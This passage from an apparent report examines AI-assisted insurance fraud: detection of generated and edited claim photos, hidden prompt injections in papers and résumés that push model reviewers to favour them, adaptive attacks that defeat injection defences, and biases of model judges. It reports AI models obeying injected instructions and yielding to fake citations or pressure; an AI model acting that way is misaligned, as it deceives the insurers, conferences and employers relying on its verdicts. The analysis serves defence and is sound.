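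Surveys of the public don't depend on detecting fraud, but they measure attitudes. In Verisk's survey, 36% of consumers thought there was at least some likelihood that they would make a small edit to strengthen a claim, even one the insurer's rules forbid. The figure was 55% for Generation Z and 12% for baby boomers. A small edit could be anything from brightening a photo to raising the total on a receipt. Far fewer people approved of plainly dishonest edits. Exaggerating damage was acceptable to 15%, and creating a photo of damage that never occurred was acceptable to 13%.

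Survey answers also depend on wording. When Verisk asked about making damage look worse, 65% called it unacceptable. The remaining 35% is more than twice the share who called exaggeration acceptable in the other question. A hypothetical edit has no consequences for the respondent, while some people who would cheat will not tell a pollster.

In Admiral's survey, 13% of people admitted to having inflated a claim. This is the share of people rather than of claims. If everyone had made five claims and the 13% had inflated one each, only 2.6% of claims would have been inflated.

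Industry surveys have different weaknesses. In Verisk's survey of claims professionals, 98% agreed that AI editing tools are driving a rise in fraud, and 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. The 99% figure doesn't show how common such documents are, because someone who saw one doctored invoice all year would give the same answer as someone who sees ten a day. Two-thirds also believed that such fraud often goes undetected, which is plausible but not something they could have observed. MoneySuperMarket, a British price-comparison site, cites a similar survey by the claims-software company Sprout.AI, in which 65% of UK claims handlers had noticed more fraud since 2021. Verisk and Sprout.AI both sell products to insurers, so they stand to benefit when insurers worry about fraud.

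None of these figures covers AI alone. The closest is an older one from the insurer Allianz, also cited by MoneySuperMarket. It shows a 300% increase, over a period that began in 2021, in cases where people used apps to distort real images, videos and documents. It includes ordinary editing apps as well as AI, and leaves out scenes generated from nothing. It is also given without a starting number, so the rise could be from 10 cases to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. To measure the use of AI separately, an insurer would have to fully investigate a random sample of claims, including those that didn't look suspicious, and record how the false ones were made.

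## Can people or AI recognise a fake photo?

An insurer can't count the fake photos it has paid claims on, because it doesn't know which they are. Researchers can instead make fakes, mix them with genuine photos and count how many go undetected. Tan and colleagues did this with the kind of photos submitted with small claims. They collected 200 genuine photos in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, torn clothes and receipts, and favoured poorly lit, blurred and badly framed pictures over polished ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each photo, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The collection, SLED-1400, contains the 200 genuine photos and 1,200 fakes of similar scenes.

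The judges were 136 adults recruited online, four multimodal models and three detectors. Each person saw 20 pictures, half of them fake, and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". The models and detectors judged all 1,400 pictures.

### How well people did

Leaving aside the few "unsure" answers, people were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine photos. For both people and the models, the share of fakes caught depended mostly on which generator had made the picture.

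| Generator | Fakes caught by people | Average of the four models | Best of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 28.0% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 14.0% |

People were a little more suspicious of the best fakes, made by Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, than of genuine photos, though not by enough to settle a claim. They caught about half of these fakes and wrongly called 35.8% of genuine photos fake. Tan and colleagues call the results on these fakes indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%. That is slightly too harsh, since people guessing "fake" 35.8% of the time would have caught only 35.8% of the fakes.

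People wrongly rejected receipts most often, calling 51.3% of the genuine ones fake. In their written reasons, they cited creases, warping and crooked text, all of which real till receipts have. For car damage, they rejected 38.0% of genuine photos and accepted 27.8% of fakes. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, presumably because people spent longer on the difficult pictures.

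Claims handlers work under different conditions from these participants, who had no forensic training, could not zoom in, and had no policy, claim history or story to compare with the picture. But the participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, which a handler with a queue of ordinary claims has no particular reason to suspect.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The four models accepted every genuine photo and caught between 32.2% (GPT-5.1) and 57.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the fakes. GPT-5.1 was right on 41.9% of all images. That is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but above the 14.3% that a program would have scored by calling every image real, since six in seven were fake.

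These results depend on the assessor's threshold and on its sensitivity, which is how well its suspicion scores separate fakes from genuine photos. An assessor with good sensitivity but a very high threshold will accept most fakes, even though it rates them as more suspicious than genuine photos. Lowering its threshold would help it catch more of them.

To measure sensitivity alone, Tan and colleagues combined each model's verdict and stated confidence into a single "looks synthetic" score, and calculated how often a fake scored higher than a genuine photo. This happened 81% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro and 75% for GPT-5.1, compared with 69% for people. Only Qwen3-VL did worse than people, at 61%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models detect more than their verdicts suggest.

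This is truer of some models than others. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 57.8% of fakes and no genuine photos, so its verdicts alone put 57.8% of pairs in the right order and leave the rest tied. Counting each tie as half, as is usual, gives 78.9%. Its confidence ratings added only about two points to that. GPT-5.1's verdicts alone score 66.1%, and its ratings added nine points. An insurer using GPT-5.1 could therefore catch more fakes by also flagging pictures that the model accepted with less than full confidence. Qwen3-VL's ratings made the order worse.

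GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it gave 7, so an insurer could not trust its confident verdicts and check only the rest. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

Nobody appears to have repeated the SLED-1400 test with the models that have since replaced these four. The closest test of newer ones used portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 198 images to 19 models and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults. They measured sensitivity with a standard statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

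d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine photos rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an assessor that catches 84% of fakes but also rejects 16% of genuine photos has a d′ of about 2. Adults in their twenties averaged 2.33. Two models released in July 2026 did clearly better. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 3.13 and Anthropic's claude-fable-5 scored 3.41.

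Claude-fable-5 caught every fake but rejected 22.7% of the genuine portraits, while gpt-5.6-sol missed 12.9% of the fakes and rejected only 1.5% of the genuine portraits. Averaged across fakes and genuine photos, accuracy was 88.6% for claude-fable-5 and 92.8% for gpt-5.6-sol. Both models are good at the task, but an insurer that switched from one to the other without adjusting the threshold would get fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

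The verdicts were also unstable. Kim and colleagues gave each model four labelled examples before the test, then repeated the test with different examples. Over six runs, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of this variation was random and unrelated to the examples, so a claimant who submits the same photo twice may get different verdicts.

A model's written reasons are little help in deciding which of its verdicts to trust. In the SLED-1400 test, 96% of GPT-5.1's explanations for accepting a picture used stock phrases about natural lighting and a lack of visible artefacts, which would fit almost any photo. In the portrait test, models' explanations mentioned over-smooth skin both when the models caught a fake and when they wrongly rejected a real face.

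### Four models that miss the same fakes

If one model misses many fakes, an insurer might run several and flag any picture that at least one of them calls fake. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. The average model in the SLED-1400 test missed 56% of the fakes, so four independent models would all miss the same one about 10% of the time:

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.10

In fact, all four models missed 38.8% of the fakes. They also all caught 27.4%, where independence would predict about 4%.

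Much of the overlap arises because Qwen-Image-Plus pictures were easy for every model and Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures were hard. If each model erred at random within each generator's pictures, all four would still miss about 29%, by a rough calculation from the published rates. This accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 10% and 38.8%. The rest is because the models also tend to miss the same pictures from a given generator.

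A dishonest claimant can choose the generator, so the average detection rate across six generators is too optimistic. The four models caught 14.0%, 7.0%, 1.5% and 1.0% of the fakes made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Even if no two models caught the same picture, together they would have caught only 23.5%, so at least 76.5% got past all four.

The test also makes the assessor's job easier than it would be in practice, because Tan and colleagues gave each generator one attempt at each scene and kept whatever came out. A cheat can make twenty pictures of a cracked phone and send the best one.

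### What people add

The models shared more of their mistakes with each other than with people. On a scale where 1 means two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same images and 0 means their results are unrelated, pairs of models scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and people paired with a model scored between 0.26 and 0.34.

This is partly because people judged whether a scene made sense. One fake showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models accepted it with high confidence and described its lighting and texture as natural.

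Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true of 10.4%. Both groups were mostly wrong on another 15.2%, so a referee who always knew which group to believe would still have got those images wrong. These figures are approximate, since each image had fewer than three human judgements on average.

A real refund desk has no such referee, so it needs a rule for when people and models disagree. Because the models never called a genuine photo fake, the desk could act on their "fake" verdicts and send everything else to a person. That would catch more fakes than either the models or the person alone, but the person would still reject about a third of the genuine photos, denying refunds to honest claimants.

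A better model might catch some of the 15.2% that fooled both the untrained people and the four models from 2025. Tan and colleagues argue that no method based on looking at the picture can authenticate these, but their data support this only for the people and models they tested. Until a better model catches them, an insurer would need evidence from outside the picture, such as a provenance record or an audit.

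### How detectors work, and why they age

Developers build a dedicated detector by training a neural network on many genuine and generated images to tell them apart. Some networks learn to detect small traces that a generator leaves in the pixels, such as unnatural regularities in fine texture. Others build on an existing network that already recognises objects and scenes, and learn which of its internal features differ between the two groups. The finished detector gives each new image a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold between genuine and generated is usually 0.5.

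The three detectors that Tan and colleagues tested did much worse than the general models. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, another caught 1.2% and the best caught 9.2%. The detectors dated from 2020 to 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the best detectors available now. They do show that a detector can become outdated quickly, because it learns the traces left by the generators of its time and a new generator may not leave them.

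More recent detectors have the same weakness. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors' results on GenImage, a collection whose newest generator dates from 2022, with their results on pictures from current generators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photos accepted, so guessing scores 50%. On this measure, detectors that had scored 91–96% on GenImage fell to 52–79% on wholly generated pictures and 43–67% on genuine photos in which AI had altered one part. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor says which generators the test included.

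General models also miss many fakes from new generators. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six multimodal models with AI-generated faces. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most accurate at 78.8%, but on average the six detected only 50.4% of the faces made by Google's Gemini 3.

### Fakes that have circulated in public

Fake images that circulate online may have been edited, cropped, screenshotted or compressed before anybody assesses them, while laboratory fakes come straight from the generator. To test detectors on such images, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted an image as fake only if they had specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photo. The study tested 24 programs: ten detectors, six multimodal models specially trained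 to spot fakes, and eight general multimodal models.

| Type of program | Fakes caught | Genuine photos rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specially trained multimodal models (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General multimodal models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Best single program (Gemini-3.8-Flash) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

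The detector that did best on eight earlier collections, with an average balanced accuracy of 95.0%, scored 60.6% in this test. Gpt-5.6-sol caught 40.5% of these fakes, compared with 87.1% of the fake portraits. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the portraits came from two mid-2025 generators and the model saw labelled examples first. In this test, Yu and colleagues gave it no examples and ran it without extended reasoning.

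Some of the general models' success came from clues that a claim photo would lack. For 126 fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a crop showing only the picture. Cropping slightly improved the detectors' results, but the share of fakes that general models caught fell by 12.8 percentage points. It fell by 44.8 points for the 12 posts where cropping removed both text describing the event and a label or watermark revealing the use of AI. General models also used their knowledge of public events, which they would not have for a dent in a private car. For example, one correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the fires in question.

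Social media compression makes the collection harder to judge than photos sent to an insurer, because it can destroy traces that would survive in a photo uploaded directly from a phone. But the collection is also easier in one respect, because a fake could enter it only if somebody had exposed it, so fakes that fooled everyone are missing.

Very different kinds of program made the same mistakes here too. For 37% of the 600 fakes, at least three-quarters of the 24 programs accepted the photo as genuine. Flagging every photo that any program flags would catch all but eight of the fakes, but it would seriously harm honest people by flagging at least 49.5% of the genuine photos, the share that one program rejected on its own.

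Smaller combinations have the same problem in a milder form. Yu and colleagues paired each detector with each general model and flagged an image if either called it fake. The typical pair caught 9.4 percentage points more of the fakes than the general model alone, but also flagged 9.0 points more of the genuine photos. If an insurer received 1,000 photos, 50 of them fake, adding the detector would catch about five more fakes and flag about 86 more genuine photos. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs.

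### Small edits to real photos

Every fake in SLED-1400 is a fully generated image. Claimants who exaggerate a real loss, or who add a crack or some mould as in the cases Zhang and colleagues heard about, don't need to generate a whole image. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that someone without editing skills can add realistic damage to a photo of an intact car and choose where the damage appears and how severe it is. Most of the resulting image is a genuine photo of the right object.

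One of the images in WildAIGC-Bench had been submitted as evidence. According to a Chinese newspaper, somebody used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a photo of a storefront, then sent it in as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Yu and colleagues also had the original photo, and none of the 24 programs both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

The test used 20 pairs of pictures, each an original and an edited version. A program that guessed at random would classify both pictures correctly in about five pairs. Only four of the 24 programs did better than that. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got eight pairs right, and Gpt-5.6-sol got one. In 17 pairs, most programs accepted both pictures as genuine. Part of the problem was the threshold for calling a picture fake. One detector gave the edited version a higher suspicion score in 13 pairs but classified both pictures correctly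 in only four. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the programs, but enough to show that small edits often go undetected.

Some commercial detectors seem to do much better, with reported accuracy above 90% on edited photos. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this accuracy has little to do with the edited content. Many AI editing tools compress the whole photo, redraw the chosen area in compressed form, and expand everything back into pixels. Compression removes some of the fine random noise from the camera sensor, even in areas the user didn't edit. A detector can learn to flag the missing noise without learning anything about what the tool drew.

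Nebioglu and colleagues edited 30,000 photos, then restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area, leaving the fake part unchanged. On samples of 1,000 images, the commercial detector Hive Moderation caught 83.4% of the edited photos before this restoration and 10.2% after it. Its competitor Sightengine went from 86.2% to 12.0%. Both detectors' overall accuracy, which also counts genuine photos, fell from over 90% to about 55%.

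Pasting the pixels back might have confused the detectors in some other way, so Nebioglu and colleagues also ran genuine photos through the compression step without editing them. A research detector flagged 91% of these as fake, but only 11% of the edited photos with restored backgrounds, so it was detecting the processing rather than the forgery. An honest claimant who sharpens a blurry photo with an AI tool could leave the same trace.

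Cheats don't have to know any of this, because popular editing programs offer settings that leave the background untouched. Newer editing models also tend to alter the background less. The experiment used fairly old models and could not cover commercial tools that redraw the whole photo without showing which area they changed.

In a separate test, 153 people recognised 63.8% of ordinary edits and 56.2% of those with restored backgrounds, and wrongly rejected 28.4% of genuine photos. They caught far more of the restored edits than the commercial detectors did, but also rejected many more genuine photos. Nearly all the decline in recognition came from pictures of faces. On indoor scenes, which are closer to claim photos, restoring the background made almost no difference to how many edits people recognised.

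Training on harder examples helps somewhat. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of ordinary edits and edits with restored backgrounds. It was right 88.8% of the time on ordinary edits and 69.4% on restored ones, but only 58.6% on restored edits from a tool it hadn't been trained on.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, report better results from a larger effort. Their benchmark, PIXAR, contains more than 380,000 pairs of original and edited photos for training and 40,000 for testing. The edits include removing, replacing and recolouring objects, and six recent image generators produced those in the test set. Reviewers discarded unconvincing edits, as a careful cheat would. An existing detector caught 13.6% of the edited test photos and accepted 88.2% of the genuine ones. After retraining on PIXAR, it caught 74.9% and accepted 89.9%.

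Finding the edit within the photo proved harder. An appraiser needs to know where it is to judge whether it affects the repair bill, as a deepened dent would but a retouched sky wouldn't. Shang and colleagues measured the overlap between the area the retrained detector marked and the pixels that had changed, as a percentage of the total area covered by either. The detector scored 18.1%. Ten people who drew boxes around suspected edits scored 10.7%, although boxes are too crude to score highly on this measure.

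The retrained detector's performance again depended on which model generated the edits. It was retrained on edits from Qwen-Image, and marked 56.5% of the altered pixels in test edits from that model but only 16.5% in edits from GPT-Image-1.5. The plausibility of the edit also matters, and a scratch on a car door is highly plausible. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) compares plausible and absurd edits to the same photos, and reports that programs have more trouble locating the plausible ones across all six types of absurdity tested.

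## Can evidence be built to mislead the AI that reads it?

A claimant who knows that a program reads the evidence first can change a photo or document in a way that affects only the program's assessment and still looks ordinary to people. She could alter pixels too slightly for anyone to see, hide instructions to a language model in an invoice, or write her account in a style that such models tend to rate highly.

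### Changes too small to see

An image classifier turns the brightness values of a photo's pixels into a score, such as a detector's rating of how suspicious the photo is. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

The alteration can be tiny because it is spread over many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a million brightness values by a weight of either +0.00001 or −0.00001 and adds the results. Someone who knows the weights can shift every pixel by two levels out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.00002, but together they lower it by 20. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

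Keeping an AI assessor's weights private does not prevent a claimant from building evidence that misleads it, because the claimant can search for a working change by trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers kept publishing defences that variants of simple, known attacks then broke. Training a classifier on attacks optimised against it as it learns helps, but only against the kinds of change included in the training. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as open after more than a decade of research.

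None of the fraud cases described earlier involved an adversarial example. Generating a picture of a deeper dent is an easier way to fool a damage model than crafting an adversarial example, and the picture may also convince an appraiser. An adversarial example would be more useful to someone who already has a generated picture and needs to get it past a detector.

### Instructions inside the evidence

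A language model usually receives its task and the documents it has to read as one long text. For example, an insurer's request to assess a claim may come first, followed by the driver's note and the garage's invoice. This format does not force the model to treat the invoice only as evidence. In a prompt injection, somebody puts text in a document, and the model takes that text as an instruction.

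Besides text that demands a verdict, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, covers résumés containing claims that someone in authority has waived a requirement, and text meant to lower the standard of proof. A filter may struggle with the last kind because it resembles guidance a real employer might give.

### Hidden requests in scientific papers

The best-documented case comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The authors are like claimants, and some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot to assess.

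In July 2025 reporters at Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions for AI readers to give a favourable review in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review), according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The instructions were in white or tiny letters that people would not notice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counted 18 such papers. One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. That defence is weak because a harmless marker would be enough for such a test, and a request for praise also helps the author.

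Early tests gave conflicting answers about whether hidden requests for praise worked. In *Publish to Perish*, a small test from August 2025, GPT-4o gave two papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without hidden text, so a request for praise had little room to raise them. Lin found that hidden requests had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Keuper (2025) examined 1,000 AI reviews in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* and found that simple injections could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers anyway.

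A larger study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by looking at papers the models had not already rated highly. It had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without one hidden instruction. A font hid the instruction by showing people harmless words in place of the ones in the file. For six of the models, the table gives the share of papers rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction that rose to 8 or more with it.

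| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 came out within three months of each other, so age alone does not explain the differences. A model's result on one set of papers can also be a poor predictor of its result on the next. GPT-4o-mini's result, for example, fell between the two ICLR years.

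The percentages can be misleading because the models had very different standards to begin with. Gemini-3-Flash rated 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, or about 40 of some 300, and the instruction promoted about 25 of them. The other 260 or so were rated 8 or higher without any attack, so the model's leniency would have been a bigger problem than hidden text for a conference relying on it.

The study may also understate what a determined author could do. Li and colleagues used a single instruction for the main comparison, and the effect changed a great deal when they varied the wording for Gemini-3-Flash.

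### How conferences responded

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML's *Publication Ethics* still classes hidden requests to those models as misconduct. It rejects the excuse that they would affect only reviewers who broke the rules, and compares them to bribing a reviewer who is not allowed to take bribes. The organisers found a handful of such requests among the accepted papers. Because the conference was about a week away, they did not reject the papers, but they reported the authors to the conference's board. ICML's later *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions over one hidden request, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

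The organisers of ICML 2026 then used the same technique on reviewers. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among these 506.

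This is strong evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory. The reviewers used whatever AI tools they liked, and the organisers caught only those who left the phrases in. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But a request to include a stock phrase is harmless, and a model that complies may still not raise a score when asked.

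NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 papers and unintentionally misled a reviewer. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer found one and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had inserted it. He changed his mind after finding another in a second paper. An insurer that finds hidden text in an invoice would likewise not know whether the claimant, the garage or the software that produced the file had put it there.

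### Hidden facts in job applications

Job applicants have been hiding text for longer than authors have. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1% for hidden text. More than 90% of these contained no hidden instructions, only supposed facts such as extra skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some dated from 2019, when the likely target was keyword-matching software. In the dataset covering the longest period, the rate was 0.6–0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

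In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rank invented résumés from ten equally qualified candidates. They then hid one sentence in a single résumé, either praising the candidate or telling the model to put the candidate first. Over 100 rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2, both sentences raised the résumé by more than four places on average. The largest possible average gain was about 4.5 places, because an average résumé starts in the middle. With GPT-4o-mini, praise raised the résumé by 0.6 places and the instruction raised it by 2.4. The study measured changes in ranking, not whether the hidden text got anybody an interview.

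In another test, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average. If the model had otherwise ranked candidates by experience, the less experienced ones would have started in eighth place on average, so most of them must have risen to the top or close to it.

The advantage disappeared once about 80% of equally qualified candidates used the trick, because they were competing for the same top places. But insurers and refund desks usually judge each claim separately, so one claimant's injection doesn't cancel out another's.

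### Wording that language models favour

A claimant can also influence a model with ordinary, visible writing. Researchers often use language models as judges, to score an answer or choose the better of two. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews evidence that irrelevant features affect their verdicts, and that they favour longer answers, fluent but less accurate ones, attractive formatting and appeals to authority. Unlike people, they also penalise expressions of uncertainty. A driver who honestly writes that another car "must have" hit hers could therefore do worse than a liar who describes the collision with confidence.

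Newer models tend to be less susceptible, but not immune. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found an overall susceptibility of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested more recent judges by editing answers in ways that should not affect which is better, then counting how many verdicts changed. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of every text-generating judge's verdicts, including those of Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry changed 91% of the verdicts of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The judges were much better at noticing bad arguments. Opus detected 93% of the fallacies that the researchers inserted into better answers.

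These comparisons were between answers to questions, so the percentages may not apply to insurance claims. But the results suggest that a judge can reason well about the text it is given and still give weight to a source that doesn't exist. They also suggest that an honest claimant could lose out for being furious about a damaged car.

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly changes an answer's style and learns which changes raise an AI judge's score. Claimants who can chat with the judge may also influence its verdict by arguing. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges gave consistent verdicts when asked again neutrally, but often reversed them when someone argued, especially someone who claimed authority.

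### Defences that rely on the model

An insurer can try to stop the model from treating evidence as instructions. It can put markers around trusted text, repeat the task after the claimant's documents, use a model trained to ignore instructions in those documents, or first run a filter that looks for injections. These defences depend on a model being able to tell evidence from instructions even when somebody has worked out how to blur the boundary.

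That assumption has held up badly against attackers who adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden answers. Markers and repetition had kept attackers' success rate as low as 1% against a fixed set of known injections, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same two defences. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed to stop more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth failed to stop 71%. Many of these attacks tried to make an AI agent take an unwanted action rather than approve a claim, but they exploited the same confusion between data and instructions.

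Current models are more resistant. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the best of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% with the largest number of queries allowed. Few people could submit 150 versions of the same insurance claim without attracting attention, but a claimant could practise on the insurer's model elsewhere if it is publicly available.

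### Defences outside the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose limiting what an injected instruction can achieve, because they assume some will get through. In one design, an isolated model reads a document and may return only facts in a fixed format, such as a date, an amount or an item from a list. Ordinary code, or a second model that never sees the document, then makes the decision. A field that accepts only a number cannot pass on a demand for approval or an angry tone.

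This assumes that the insurer can list the facts it needs in advance, which is easier for an invoice than for an account of how a door got dented. The extracted facts can also be wrong. For example, hidden text could make the isolated model report $4,100 for an invoice that visibly totals $1,400. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker who tricks such a model into classifying a file as an invoice could have achieved the same by supplying a real invoice. That is less reassuring for an insurer, because a dishonest claimant wants it to accept a false fact.

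Ordinary code can check some of a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a check in ordinary code stopped all 15,000 attacks against it. The model had to keep secrets, and code can search an answer for a known secret. Code cannot detect a wrongly approved claim so easily, though it can block a payment above the policy limit.

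Another design gives each document to a separate, isolated model and combines the results in code, which limits how much any one document can affect the outcome. In résumé screening, this stops one applicant's hidden text from affecting how the model reads the others. It protects an insurer less, because the same claimant often supplies the photos, the invoice and the note, and can put an injection in each. It would help more if someone else supplied some of the documents. Both isolation designs are supported by reasoning about which attacks they make impossible, not by tests against attackers seeking a favourable verdict.

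Insurers can also compare what a person sees with what the model receives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this with résumés by giving a multimodal model a picture of each page and the text extracted from the file. They estimate that 92.7% of the résumés the model flagged contained deliberately hidden text. Two general-purpose injection detectors caught only 5% and 7% of a set of confirmed cases, because a hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one. A third caught 87%, but it flagged almost every résumé.

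The number of cases the comparison missed is less certain. The researchers checked 100 résumés that had passed both this test and a simpler one based on font size and colour, and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more than 1,800 cases among the 61,151 résumés that passed, about twice as many as the two methods had flagged.

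The comparison also detects only hidden text, so it would miss a fake citation or an instruction in plain view. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test it against applicants who knew how it worked. They found no résumés with text that a program had optimised to fool a model, but warn that such attacks could get past detectors built for simpler attacks.

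## What happens when claimants respond to the decision rule?

An insurer that starts checking invoices for hidden text will catch some of it until claimants hear about the check and try something else. To choose a rule that still works afterwards, the insurer has to predict how they will respond. The field of strategic classification studies this problem. It takes its name from a paper by Hardt and colleagues that models the problem as a game.

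### A game with two moves

The assessor moves first and publishes a rule f, where f(y) is 1 if it would pay a claimant who submits y and 0 if it would not. The claimant then decides what to send. Write x for her truthful submission and c(x, y) for the cost of sending y instead. If the payment is worth 1 to her, then:

best response = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

If the truth passes, the claimant sends it. If it doesn't, she finds the cheapest submission that passes and sends that if it costs less than the payment is worth. Otherwise she tells the truth and accepts the refusal, because a lie that fails is wasted effort. Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1 rather than 0, so passing gains a claimant 2 in their version, but she chooses in the same way.

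Now let h(x) be 1 if the claim deserves payment and 0 if it does not. The assessor's objective is:

choose f to maximise the probability that f(best response to f) = h(x)

The probability is over the whole population of claims. The objective depends only on whether the right people receive money, regardless of what they submitted. A rule can therefore achieve a perfect score even if half the submissions are exaggerated, provided the assessor allowed for the exaggeration when choosing the rule.

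### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an insurer scores the damage in each photo from 0 to 10, and true severity is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. Claims with a true severity of 6 or above deserve payment. The payment is worth 1 to the claimant and each point of exaggeration costs her 0.5, so nobody will exaggerate by more than two points. Assume that a claimant who would just break even by exaggerating does so.

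With a threshold of 6, the insurer pays everyone whose true severity is at least 4, including a third of the people who don't deserve payment. With a threshold of 8, a claimant whose true severity is 6 breaks even by exaggerating to 8, while one at 5.9 would have to spend 1.05 to gain 1. The insurer then pays everyone who deserves it and no one else, but claimants between 6 and 8 have to exaggerate to get what they are owed.

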